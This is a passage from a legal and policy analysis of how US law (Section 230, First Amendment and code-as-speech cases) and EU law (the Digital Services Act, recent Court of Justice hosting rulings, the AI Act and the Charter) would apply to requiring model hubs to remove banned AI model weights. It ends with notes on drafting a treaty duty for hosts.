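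Even a hub that is likely to win can face a long case. In August 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and gives nobody a right to avoid trial. A company whose motion to dismiss fails must usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. EFF, a digital rights group, objects, citing the full court's 2008 ruling that the section should also spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". The case is one of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. In March a jury had awarded $3 million to a young woman after finding Meta and YouTube negligent, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). A small model hub might delete a file to avoid the years of litigation that Meta can afford.

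### The exceptions

Under Section 230(e), the immunity does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, state laws "consistent with" the section, or certain laws against sex trafficking. Congress could therefore make it a federal crime to knowingly host banned weights without amending Section 230. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* wouldn't prevent this either, because it interpreted copyright law, and Congress can make knowledge enough for a new offense.

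Section 230 bars claims and liability under any state or local law that conflicts with it. If California alone banned certain weights, the state could punish a developer for publishing its own model, but a hub that stored the model for someone else would have a strong defense.

Whether Section 230 would protect the hub from a federal agency's fine is less clear. The exception for federal law covers only criminal law. Congress added a separate exception to let trafficking victims bring federal civil suits, which suggests that the immunity would otherwise have applied. A careful drafter would also add an exception for civil fines.

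| Who acts against the hub | Does Section 230 stand in the way? | What Congress would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutor | No | Create the offense |
| Federal agency seeking a fine | Possibly | Create the duty and exempt it from Section 230 |
| Injured person suing under a new federal law | Probably | Create the right to sue and exempt it |
| State prosecutor | Yes, if a user supplied the file | Add an exception for state charges |
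| Injured person suing under state law | Usually | Add an exception for those suits |

Criminal law alone would be a crude way to enforce a ban on hosting. The Justice Department would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and it might not think a slow response to one notice was worth a prosecution. Fines would suit such delays better. But if the main concern is a large American company that has received a clear notice, the threat of prosecution may be enough, and Congress could pass a criminal law without reopening the argument over Section 230.

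### FOSTA as a model for an amendment

Congress has made one substantial exception to Section 230 for a particular kind of harm. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) became law in April 2018. It made it a federal crime to operate an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also added a fifth paragraph to Section 230(e).

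The new paragraph is short, and someone drafting a law on weights could copy its structure. Under it, Section 230 does not limit a civil claim under the federal trafficking statute if the conduct behind the claim amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking. State prosecutors may also bring charges, but only for conduct that would violate one of two federal criminal provisions. For the new prostitution offense, promoting or facilitating prostitution must also be illegal in the place the defendant targeted.

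Adapted to weights, the FOSTA paragraph would let states prosecute hosts, and injured people sue them, only for conduct that the federal ban already covered. Hosts would then follow one definition of banned weights instead of fifty. FOSTA also left in place the part of Section 230 that protects companies when they remove objectionable material in good faith. An amendment on weights should do the same. Otherwise, a hub that removed a suspicious derivative would have to worry about a lawsuit from the uploader.

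The new federal crime is a poor template in one respect, because it requires intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. A hub that leaves a banned model online is usually indifferent to what people do with it, and a prosecutor could rarely prove more than indifference. An offense for hosting weights would therefore have to depend on knowledge rather than intent.

Senator Warner's office published a redline of Section 230 that includes language about court orders "preventing dissemination of material". An amendment based on such orders could leave hosts immune from damages but allow a judge to order them to remove a file. That would be a smaller change than FOSTA and would probably worry hosts less, although someone would have to go to court over each file.

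Some members of Congress want to repeal Section 230. Congress had not done so by late 2026, when Fight for the Future was still asking people, on its campaign page *Bad Internet Bills*, to oppose efforts to "sunset" the section, meaning to set a date on which it would expire. Repeal wouldn't create a ban on weights. The immunity would no longer block the hospital's lawsuit, but the hospital would still have to prove negligence. The same would be true for anyone injured with a model that no government had banned. Hubs would face more lawsuits over permitted models without a clear duty to remove the banned ones.

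### Liability without knowledge

The First Amendment limits how strict a ban could be, even if the banned weights themselves have no protection. In the leading case, *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in his shop, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Court accepted that obscenity has no constitutional protection. But it reasoned that a bookseller who could go to jail for a book he hadn't read would sell only the books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too.

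The argument applies with some force to a hub like Hugging Face. If strict liability led it to check every upload or refuse uploads from people it didn't know, it would hold back lawful models, along with the datasets, code and documentation that people upload with them. The government might answer that software can compare files far faster than a bookseller can read. That is true for exact copies of a banned model, but much less so for derivatives.

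*Smith* did not establish how much a seller must know. In a 1974 obscenity case, the Court held that prosecutors must prove that a seller knew the nature of the material, but not that he knew it was illegal. By analogy, a hub would be liable only if it knew which model it was hosting, but misunderstanding the ban would not be a defense.

### Code as speech

Whether the First Amendment protects weights themselves is a harder question. The closest cases are about computer code, and the leading ones are about 25 years old. Judge Krause reviewed them in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

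*Bernstein*, decided in 1999, concerned a professor who needed a government license to publish an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code, the version that people write and read, was expressive because cryptographers used such code to state their ideas exactly and to check one another's work. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision isn't binding.

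In *Junger* (2000), which concerned the same licensing rules, the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges thought courts should consider what code does when deciding whether a particular regulation is justified. They called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

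*Corley* (2001) is the closest of the three to a ban on weights. Congress had banned distributing tools that break copy protection, and the defendant had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code could be speech when one programmer shares them with another. It upheld the ban anyway because the law targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, and that ability wasn't speech.

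The 2026 case was about files for making guns with a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had put them on its website. New Jersey threatened to sue in 2018, and the company took the files down, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means" to anybody in New Jersey who wasn't a licensed gun manufacturer.

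The Third Circuit rejected both the idea that all code is speech and the comparison with music. Krause wrote that playing a score is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. A law against distributing ransomware isn't unconstitutional just because somebody wrote the ransomware. The First Amendment doesn't apply to purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether it applies, a court should look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything.

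Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files did or what ideas they conveyed, and it declined a chance to add more detail. The judges therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the result as partly good for technology companies, since the court accepted that code can be speech, but whether they benefit will depend on how expressive judges find the code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in a University of Richmond law journal, calls the ruling "a new test and a new obstacle".

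The Supreme Court may decide whether communicative code is covered "without more". Defense Distributed (2026) asks it to do so in a petition filed in August, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, which usually means that at least one justice is interested. The state filed its answer on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). At the start of December, the justices had not yet decided whether to take the case.

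### How the arguments apply to weights

Weights are neither source code nor object code. No programmer wrote them, and no one can read them as text. They are also not instructions in the usual sense, because a separate program does the calculations.

A developer's lawyer would probably argue first that publishing weights serves research. Scientists use published weights to study how a model works and to test its developer's claims. A paper's description can't reproduce a model exactly, so publishing the weights is the only complete way to share the result. This argument resembles the evidence that persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*, and under *Corley* a file can be speech even if it is mainly meant for machines.

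The lawyer could then turn to the chatbot's output, which is language. The developer chose the training text and taught the model how to respond. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a platform creates its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and a developer could claim to have done something similar. If the government bans a model because it will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the government is objecting to the content of the model's output. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech for its content, and few laws survive it. This argument is the best one against a ban because it doesn't depend on anybody being able to read the weights.

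The government would answer that most people who download weights run them and have no interest in studying them. *Corley* held that the First Amendment never applies when somebody uses code to give commands to a machine. Nor are the weights protected just because researchers can learn something from them. The Third Circuit borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. A ban on the weights would also leave the developer free to publish papers about the model, explain the training methods and criticize the ban.

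A compute cap makes the government's case stronger because it depends only on training and applies equally to a model that writes poetry and one that designs poisons. Even if a court decided that weights were speech, it would probably follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny, which the government could satisfy by showing a serious danger to public safety.

But a cap that doesn't depend on a model's output doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is either. If a lowered cap caught an older model that was no more dangerous than before, its developer would argue that the law restricted far more than it needed to. A ban based on tested abilities would fit the danger better but would look more like a restriction on content. How easy it is to defend such a ban depends on the ability. For example, it is easier to defend a ban on models that break into computers by themselves, which resemble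 machines, than a ban on models that explain how to do it, which resemble books.

### What *TikTok v. Garland* adds

In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that worked through intermediaries, much as a hosting duty would. The law made it illegal for app stores to distribute TikTok in the United States, and for hosting companies to support it there, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app. The penalty could reach $5,000 for each American user, a theoretical maximum of around $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users.

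The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, without deciding that it did. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, a reason that didn't depend on what anyone said on TikTok. They also gave weight to the government's predictions about national security, although much of the danger lay in the future. Justice Sotomayor would have held that the law affected protected speech, and Justice Gorsuch doubted that it was content-neutral, but both agreed that it was valid.

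A government defending a ban on weights would be relying on predictions too, so it would cite the case to seek the same deference. It would also point out that the court upheld a law in which Congress put the duty on app stores and hosts.

However, the Court upheld the TikTok law because of the data the app collects, and an open-weight model running on a user's own computer need not send any data to its developer. The government would instead have to rely on what people might do with the model, which brings back the argument about content. The justices also stressed that their decision was narrow and rested on TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users brought the challenge, so the Court didn't have to consider what rights an app store or a host might have. The case makes a hosting duty look more defensible than it did in 2024, but doesn't guarantee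 that a court would uphold one.

### Drafting a statute that could survive

Under *Smith*, knowledge is the safest basis for liability. Congress could make it an offense for a host to store or deliver a file after it has learned that the file is a banned model and has had a short time to remove it. The host would usually learn this from a government notice identifying the file, but the law should count knowledge from any source so that the host can't ignore what its own staff discover. That would give hosts an incentive not to look, which Congress could reduce by treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge.

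The statute would also need a narrow target. The New Jersey gun law is a useful guide because it survived a vagueness challenge. It covers files that someone may use to program a 3D printer to make a gun, and the Third Circuit held that whether a file fits that description is a question of fact, even if some cases are difficult. Whether a model was trained with more than a stated number of operations is also a question of fact, whereas a ban on "dangerous weights" would invite a vagueness challenge. Naming the banned models would be clearer still for a host, which cannot measure somebody else's training run.

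A law can have a legitimate aim and still cover too much. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images. The judge refused to suspend the law immediately, mainly because xAI had waited until three days before it took effect. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *amy klobuchar*, a collection of posts from the blog Techdirt, criticize the law for also covering images made with consent. A ban on weights would be open to similar criticism if it covered research papers, training code or tiny fragments of a model. The ban could let approved researchers obtain the weights, much as New Jersey lets licensed gun manufacturers receive files for printing guns, and this would weaken the argument that it stops scientists from communicating.

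Finally, courts would need to be able to review the ban quickly. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a state commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The distributors stopped selling the books, although no judge had found them illegal. If a court regarded weights as speech, an agency that sent hubs a list of forbidden models would be doing something uncomfortably similar. The developer, the uploader and the host should be able to challenge a listing, and the government should have to justify it.

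A hearing before the file comes down would be the safest course constitutionally. But even a model as large as Kimi K3 takes only hours to download, so people could easily copy a banned model during a week of argument. Congress could instead require hosts to suspend access as soon as they received a notice, and to restore it unless the government obtained a court order within a few days. Judges might object to even a short suspension without a court order, and they would be most likely to object if the agency could renew it without going to court.

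## Removing model weights under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation that the European Union adopted in October 2022, sets a single procedure for illegal files of every kind. It lets anyone send a takedown notice about anything that EU law or a member state's law forbids, whereas US copyright law lets only copyright owners and their agents send one.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also applies to services based outside Europe if they have a "substantial connection" to the EU, such as an office there, a large number of users relative to a member state's population, or a version aimed at a particular country. Being reachable from Europe isn't enough, so a small foreign hub with few European users could fall outside the DSA.

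### Where the illegality comes from

The DSA does not itself make any file illegal. It defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, whatever the subject of that law. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, add that information counts "irrespective of its form". This wording would make it hard for a hub to argue that the law does not cover weights, an argument it might make in the United States. The recitals also explain that the exemptions only determine when a company cannot be liable, so some other law has to make it liable in the first place.

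If the EU banned the distribution of certain weights, the whole DSA procedure would apply to them on the day the ban took effect, without any amendment to the DSA. But the ban would have to cover distribution. If a law only prohibited training above a compute cap, weights trained in violation of it might still be legal to distribute. Similarly, under the DSA's recitals, an eyewitness video of a possible crime isn't illegal content just because it shows one.

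European governments carrying out a treaty would do better to pass one ban for the whole EU, because a ban by a single member state would be weaker. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 generally puts online companies under the law of the country where they are established. Another member state can act against such a company only through a measure aimed at that specific service. Except in urgent cases, that state must first ask the home country to act, and then notify the home country and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) explains that companies don't have to obey measures taken without these notifications. The DSA also limits how far member states can add their own requirements on matters it already covers.

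### Exemptions for carrying, caching and storing

The DSA sorts intermediaries by what they do with a file, much as US copyright law does. An access provider is a "mere conduit", which isn't liable for what it carries as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the contents. A notice about a banned model would not affect this exemption.

A delivery network usually counts as a "caching" service. It must remove its temporary copy promptly once it knows that the original has been removed, or that a court or an administrative authority has ordered the original's removal. The US copyright rule mentions only court orders, not orders from administrative authorities. In Europe, an agency's order to the hub could therefore oblige the delivery network to remove its copy if it knew of the order, even while the hub was still contesting it.

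Under the DSA, a model hub is a "hosting" service. It isn't liable for a user's file if it doesn't know that the file is illegal and removes it "expeditiously" once it does. The DSA sets no deadline in hours. To be exempt from damages claims, the hub must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host* states that such awareness can lead only to damages, whereas actual knowledge can also lead to criminal liability. The EU took this approach from the American copyright safe harbor and extended it to illegal content in general.

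Cloud storage also counts as hosting under the DSA, but some duties apply only to "online platforms", meaning hosts that spread users' files to the public. A cloud company that only supplies a hub's storage is not an online platform. The recitals also recommend sending orders to the company that can act against the specific file. For a model on a hub, that would normally be the hub, since the cloud company might have to take much more than that model offline.

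None of these companies can be put under a general obligation to monitor what they carry or store. This would rule out a duty to inspect every upload for banned weights, unless the EU changed the rule. A hub may still choose to inspect uploads. Under Article 7, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), a company doesn't lose its exemption solely because it investigates in good faith. But if it finds a banned model, it has knowledge of it and must remove the file.

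### Orders from authorities

A court or agency can order a host to remove a file even if the host qualifies for the liability exemption. The order must give its legal basis, explain why the file is illegal, and identify where it is, for example by its exact web address. It must also explain how the host and the uploader can challenge it, and it can cover no more territory than strictly necessary. The host must report without undue delay whether and when it complied, and must inform the uploader.

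The DSA does not give any authority the power to order a host to remove model weights. That power, and the penalty for refusing, must come from another EU law or from national law. Unless a ban on weights gave a named agency this power, agencies could only send notices, as anyone can. A host that ignored a valid order might break both the DSA, by failing to report back, and the ban, by leaving the file up.

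### One notice from start to finish

Suppose the EU has banned a model by name, along with its derivatives, and a researcher in Lisbon finds a compressed copy on a hub under a new name. She can report it without a lawyer or any connection to the developer. The hub must provide an electronic form that is easy to find and use. She explains on the form why she thinks the file is illegal, gives its exact address, adds her name and email address, and confirms that she believes in good faith that her notice is accurate and complete.

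The hub must acknowledge the notice and then decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It must tell the sender the outcome and how to contest it. If the hub used software to make the decision or help with it, it must disclose that.

If the hub removes the file and has the uploader's contact details, it must send the uploader a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The statement must give the facts, whether the removal followed a notice, which law the file breaks and why, and how the uploader can object. A hub that relies on its own terms of use must cite the relevant term instead. Larger platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

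The uploader then has at least six months to complain to the hub free of charge, as does the researcher if the hub rejects her notice. The hub can't use software alone to decide a complaint, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. If the complaint shows that the first decision was wrong, the hub must reverse it without undue delay.

Either of them can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The service is free or nearly free for users, and a hub that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The decision isn't binding, and both sides can go to court at any point.

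Under US copyright procedure, a counter-notice brings a removed file back unless the copyright owner sues. The DSA has no equivalent, which matters for a ban because a removed model can stay offline throughout the dispute. But if the hub wrongly decides that a model is legal, the model may remain available for months while the researcher complains.

Someone who reports banned model weights could get a faster decision if she worked for a **trusted flagger**, an organization whose notices platforms must handle first. Any entity can apply to its national regulator for this status if it has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms, and submits notices carefully. A university laboratory that studies model derivatives might qualify. Platforms don't have to agree with a trusted flagger's notices, and the regulator can withdraw the status from an organization that sends too many bad ones.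 Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning, and stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

Every host needs a notice form and must give reasons for removals, but micro and small enterprises don't have to provide a complaint system, take part in outside dispute settlement or give priority to trusted flaggers. If a large hub removed a banned model, people might upload it to a small one, where fewer duties apply.

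The maximum fine for breaking the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to a summary of Article 52 on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev. Regulators can impose fines for breaches such as having no notice form or leaving notices unanswered. A hub that examined the researcher's notice properly but reached the wrong conclusion would not necessarily have broken the DSA, so the ban would have to set its own penalty for continuing to host the model.

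### When a notice gives the host knowledge

A notice doesn't automatically end the hub's liability exemption. It gives the hub knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". How often notices about weights would meet this standard depends mainly on how the ban defines what it covers.

The easiest case is a model uploaded under the name listed in the ban. A renamed but identical copy is nearly as easy, because the hub can compare the two files. Derivatives are harder. Many uploaders state which model they started from, and a notice could point to that statement. If the uploader has hidden the model's origin, whoever submits the notice needs technical evidence, and the hub may need to run tests. The DSA excuses a host from detailed *legal* work but doesn't specify how much technical work a diligent host should do.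 A court might expect more from a large hub with its own machine-learning engineers than from a volunteer project.

A compute cap on its own would produce weak notices. The complainant would have to show that the developer used more computation than the law allowed, which a hub can't check. A notice would be convincing if it cited a figure the developer had published, but much less so if it relied on an outsider's estimate. Exceptions to the ban would cause problems too. If approved researchers could lawfully share a banned model with one another, the hub might have to find out whether the uploader was approved before it could tell that the file was illegal.

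General suspicion doesn't count as knowledge either. A hub with 3 million repositories may be fairly sure that a few contain banned models, but under the recitals that doesn't give it knowledge of any particular one. Van de Kerkhof thinks the exemption has become too generous to careless hosts and wants courts to interpret it more narrowly, using the DSA's duties as a guide to what a diligent host would do. Under that reading, a hub that failed to maintain its notice system would find it harder to claim it didn't know what the notices contained.

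### WebGroup and Coyote System

A hub with a working notice system could be fairly confident of its exemption from liability until two rulings in the summer of 2026 made the exemption less certain.

On June 16, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided two French cases. In the first, WebGroup and another Czech company objected to a French demand that their pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. The second involved Coyote System, whose driving app relays users' warnings about roadside checks. French authorities can temporarily prohibit such apps from relaying warnings about certain police operations within a limited area. Coyote argued that it merely hosted its users' messages and that the prohibition would force it to monitor all of them.

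The Court held that a company loses the hosting exemption if it has either knowledge of the information or control over it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a company has control if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order of priority users' information reaches other people. This applies even if the process is automatic and nobody at the company sees the information. But "mere categorisation and indexation" to make information easier to find isn't control.

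The judges left it to the French court to decide whether Coyote had crossed this line. According to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, the app combined users' reports, discarded those that nobody had confirmed, and turned the rest into traffic information. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought this created a new body of information. A model hub that displays each upload as the user supplied it does less processing of user content than Coyote did.

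The Court added that France could impose the prohibition even if Coyote was a host. The ban on general monitoring allows obligations in specific cases, and courts could already order a host to remove content identical or similar to something a court had found illegal. ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) explains that the forbidden warnings were defined narrowly enough for software to block them without the company having to examine its users' messages.

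Under this part of the ruling, an order to block further uploads of one particular weights file would probably be lawful, since software can recognize an exact copy. An order to block every derivative would be more doubtful, because tracing the origin of an unfamiliar model would require human judgment or a fairly elaborate test.

### AGCOM v Google Ireland and Russmedia

A month later the Court ruled on a host's knowledge of content rather than its control over it. AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, had fined Google €750,000 in 2022 and ordered it to remove hundreds of YouTube videos promoting gambling, which Italian law forbids. Google shared advertising revenue with the videos' creator under a partnership. Before agreeing to the partnership, it had reviewed the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. The Court concluded that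 such a review gives a company knowledge of the videos' "essential content", so it can't claim to be a neutral host (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Multimedia platforms*, 2026).

Under the full judgment, republished in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), a host also keeps its exemption if it comes across an illegal file by chance or hears about one from somebody else, provided it then removes the file promptly. Nor does it lose the exemption by scanning uploads for illegal material. A hub can therefore look for banned weights without becoming liable for everything its software examines.

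The Court had already limited the exemption in another way in December 2025. In *Russmedia*, it held that an online marketplace could not use the exemption to escape liability under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for personal data in users' advertisements. The marketplace might have to check advertisements before publishing them. Church (2026), in *EU – The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, notes that it is unclear whether the ruling applies to other material users upload.

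If it does, a person whose private details a model had memorized might have a claim against the hub that the exemption wouldn't block. They would first have to show that the weights contained personal data and that the hub shared responsibility for it. Like authors' copyright claims, such claims would be a poor way to enforce a ban.

### A hub that ranks and recommends models

Model hubs do several things that could count as control or knowledge, and they don't all carry the same risk.

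A search box, subject tags and filters for size or language are indexing in the ordinary sense. A list that users choose to sort by date or number of downloads probably is too, because the user sets the order and the hub has no particular interest in which model comes first.

A "trending" list on the front page puts the hub's liability exemption at greater risk. The hub decides what counts as trending, the list determines which models most visitors see first, and the hub may benefit if the list keeps people coming back. Personal recommendations raise the same problem. According to the DSA's recitals, a host doesn't gain specific knowledge of illegal content merely by indexing files, offering a search function or recommending material based on users' profiles. But this doesn't settle whether the hub has control, which the Court now treats as a separate ground for losing the exemption.

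The hub is most likely to lose its hosting exemption when its staff get involved with particular models. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that a marketplace lost its neutral position by helping sellers to optimize or promote their listings. A hub that promoted a developer's model for a fee would be in a similar position. A hub might also be in that position if it examined a model before agreeing to share revenue from a paid version, as Google did with the gambling channel. If the hub compressed the weights itself and published the result, it could hardly claim that a user had supplied that file.

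Lawyers disagree about how much protection is left. Church thinks the Court has "largely swept away" the hosting exemption, because almost every modern platform uses an algorithm to decide what people see. On this view, a platform may lose the exemption by using any automatic system to recommend or moderate material. Osborne Clarke says the ruling's implications "should not be overstated", since the Court expressly protected indexing and did not condemn every use of algorithms. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* also reads the ruling narrowly, noting that the Court cited, and did not overrule, a 2021 decision that allowed YouTube to recommend videos based on users' preferences.

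The narrower reading fits model hubs better, because people often use them to search for a particular model. Church's concern applies more strongly to the front page. Even there, a court might hold that the hub lost its exemption only for the models it had chosen to promote, although the rulings don't settle this.

It is also uncertain whether the rulings apply to the DSA. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) explain in *The hosting defence* that the Court used the e-Commerce Directive because the events took place before the DSA's rules applied. The DSA's exemption has almost the same wording as the Directive's, and its recitals also refer to "knowledge of, or control over" information. But in a 2025 case about the retailer Zalando, the EU's lower court, the General Court, refused to carry the Directive's concept of an intermediary over to the DSA. Church suggests that the Court of Justice might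 also depart from the rulings because the DSA imposes many new duties on platforms in return for the exemption. Until the Court decides a case under the DSA, a cautious hub would assume that the control test applies.

A hub that lost the exemption would be liable only if it had broken some other law, which would depend on the wording of the ban. If the ban punished only hosts that knew they were storing banned weights, a hub with a trending list but no such knowledge would be safe with or without the exemption. If the ban imposed strict liability, the exemption would be the hub's main protection, and losing it could be disastrous. The Court also held that a company without host status can't rely on the Directive's prohibition on general monitoring, so a member state might try to make a hub that lost the exemption check every upload. Making knowledge part of the offense would avoid most of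 this uncertainty.

### Removal within an hour

The EU already has a faster procedure for terrorist content online. Under a 2021 regulation, a host must remove such content, or block access to it, within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The DSA leaves that regulation in force.

Unlike an ordinary notice, an order of this kind would give the host a fixed deadline, and the host wouldn't have to decide whether the file was illegal because the authority would already have done so. An hour can also be too short to download a very large model. At one gigabit per second, a user could fetch less than a third of Kimi K3 before the deadline, but at ten gigabits per second the whole file would take about 21 minutes. Smaller models download much faster.

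The one-hour deadline would not shorten any delay before the order. If an agency took two weeks to identify a derivative and prepare its reasons, removing it within an hour of the order would hardly matter. One hour is also difficult for a small host with nobody on duty at night. The deadline might be reasonable for a newly leaked model that few people have copied, but for an old derivative with thousands of downloads, a day or two would probably work nearly as well.

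The regulation covers only terrorist content, so an authority couldn't use it against a model merely because its developer had exceeded a compute cap. The EU would have to create an equivalent power for banned weights.

### Recalling a model under the AI Act

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first open discussions with the provider. This power is not aimed at hosts, because "provider" here means roughly the developer that puts the model on the market, whereas in the DSA it means the intermediary.

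This power can apply to models that are given away. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the AI Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which covers commercial supply even when the model is free. A company that released free weights to attract customers to its other products would probably be covered, but a hobbyist who uploaded a derivative for fun might not be.

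A recall works well for a model that only the developer controls, because the developer can switch it off. If the weights are open, the developer can delete its own repository but not the copies other people have downloaded, and a permissive license lets those people keep sharing them.

If the Commission used the AI Act to tell a developer to withdraw a model and the developer left it on a hub, anyone could send the hub a DSA notice arguing that the developer's upload now broke EU law. It is less clear that copies uploaded by other people would become illegal, since the Commission would have addressed its request only to the developer. A new law could close this gap by prohibiting anyone from distributing a model once the Commission had ordered its withdrawal.

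### Limits under the EU Charter

Any law banning AI model weights would have to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression and information and the freedom to conduct a business. The DSA requires hosts to respect users' rights when they remove files, and it requires authorities to balance conflicting rights fairly.

Under the Charter, EU judges could accept that publishing weights is a form of expression and still uphold the ban. American courts applying the First Amendment would probably first ask whether weights are speech, and then choose a level of scrutiny. A limit on a Charter right is valid if it is provided for by law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to a genuine public interest. ACA-Europe reports that in June 2026 the Court of Justice applied this test to a Belgian politician who had disclosed inside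 information about a possible privatization. The Court held that freedom of expression could protect such statements, but that the law could restrict them to protect the integrity of financial markets.

Preventing mass casualties or attacks on hospitals would easily count as a public interest. Proportionality would be harder to show, particularly if a compute cap had fallen low enough to cover an old and fairly harmless model. The French prohibition on roadside warnings was limited in time and area, whereas a ban on weights might be permanent and cover the whole EU. Regularly reviewing the list of banned models and giving approved researchers access to them would make a ban easier to defend.

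The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's courts, has held that notice and action can adequately protect people harmed by online material. According to van de Kerkhof, the court has also found that a host must sometimes act without waiting for a notice, so human rights law doesn't require Europe to rely on notices alone. But if a duty made hubs block many lawful models to be sure of catching a few banned ones, judges would want to know why a narrower duty wouldn't work.

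### The three laws compared

Of the main US and EU laws on hosts, only the DSA would require a host to respond when an agency or any member of the public reports a banned model.

| | DMCA takedown procedure | Section 230 | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The copyright owner or its agent | Anyone, but the law provides no procedure | Anyone |
| About what | Copyright infringement | Most material from users, though the host is usually immune | Anything illegal under EU law or a member state's law |
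| What the host must do | Remove the file promptly to keep its safe harbor, and usually restore it after a counter-notice unless the owner sues | Nothing | Decide on the notice, give reasons, and remove the file promptly once it knows the file is illegal; larger platforms must also handle complaints |
| What the host risks | A copyright lawsuit without the safe harbor, though *Cox v. Sony* has made some of these harder to win | Little, unless an exception such as federal criminal law applies | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, and liability under whichever law bans the file |

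## Drafting a treaty duty on hosts

Neither American nor European law bans hosting a model just because the model is dangerous, so a treaty would have to require each country to pass its own ban. The published drafts of AI treaties concentrate on training. A negotiator who wanted to impose a duty on hosts could borrow parts from cybercrime treaties and a recent British law, but would have to write the central clause from scratch.

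### What the treaty drafts cover

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that. They include two models whose weights anyone may download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

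The draft would let people keep using these models, because Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop them once the weights are public. It would limit further training instead. It would ban training an existing model with more than another 10²³ FLOP, and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². Anyone could modify a released model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anybody. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Many of the derivatives on a model hub probably took less computation than this, so they would be legal to make as well as to host.

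Even when a derivative breaks the limit, the draft forbids the training run but does not mention the resulting file. MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles, and none deals with hosts. The closest is a restriction on research, which bars states from sharing certain prohibited work or permitting it within their borders. That restriction covers methods of training stronger models, but not finished weights.

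The infeasibility argument is sound for controls on use, but it is weaker against a hosting duty, which is meant only to prevent new downloads. Scher and colleagues also accept that limits on training would not be enough if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run. Governments would then have to control the running of models too, and a duty on hosts would be one of the less intrusive ways to start.

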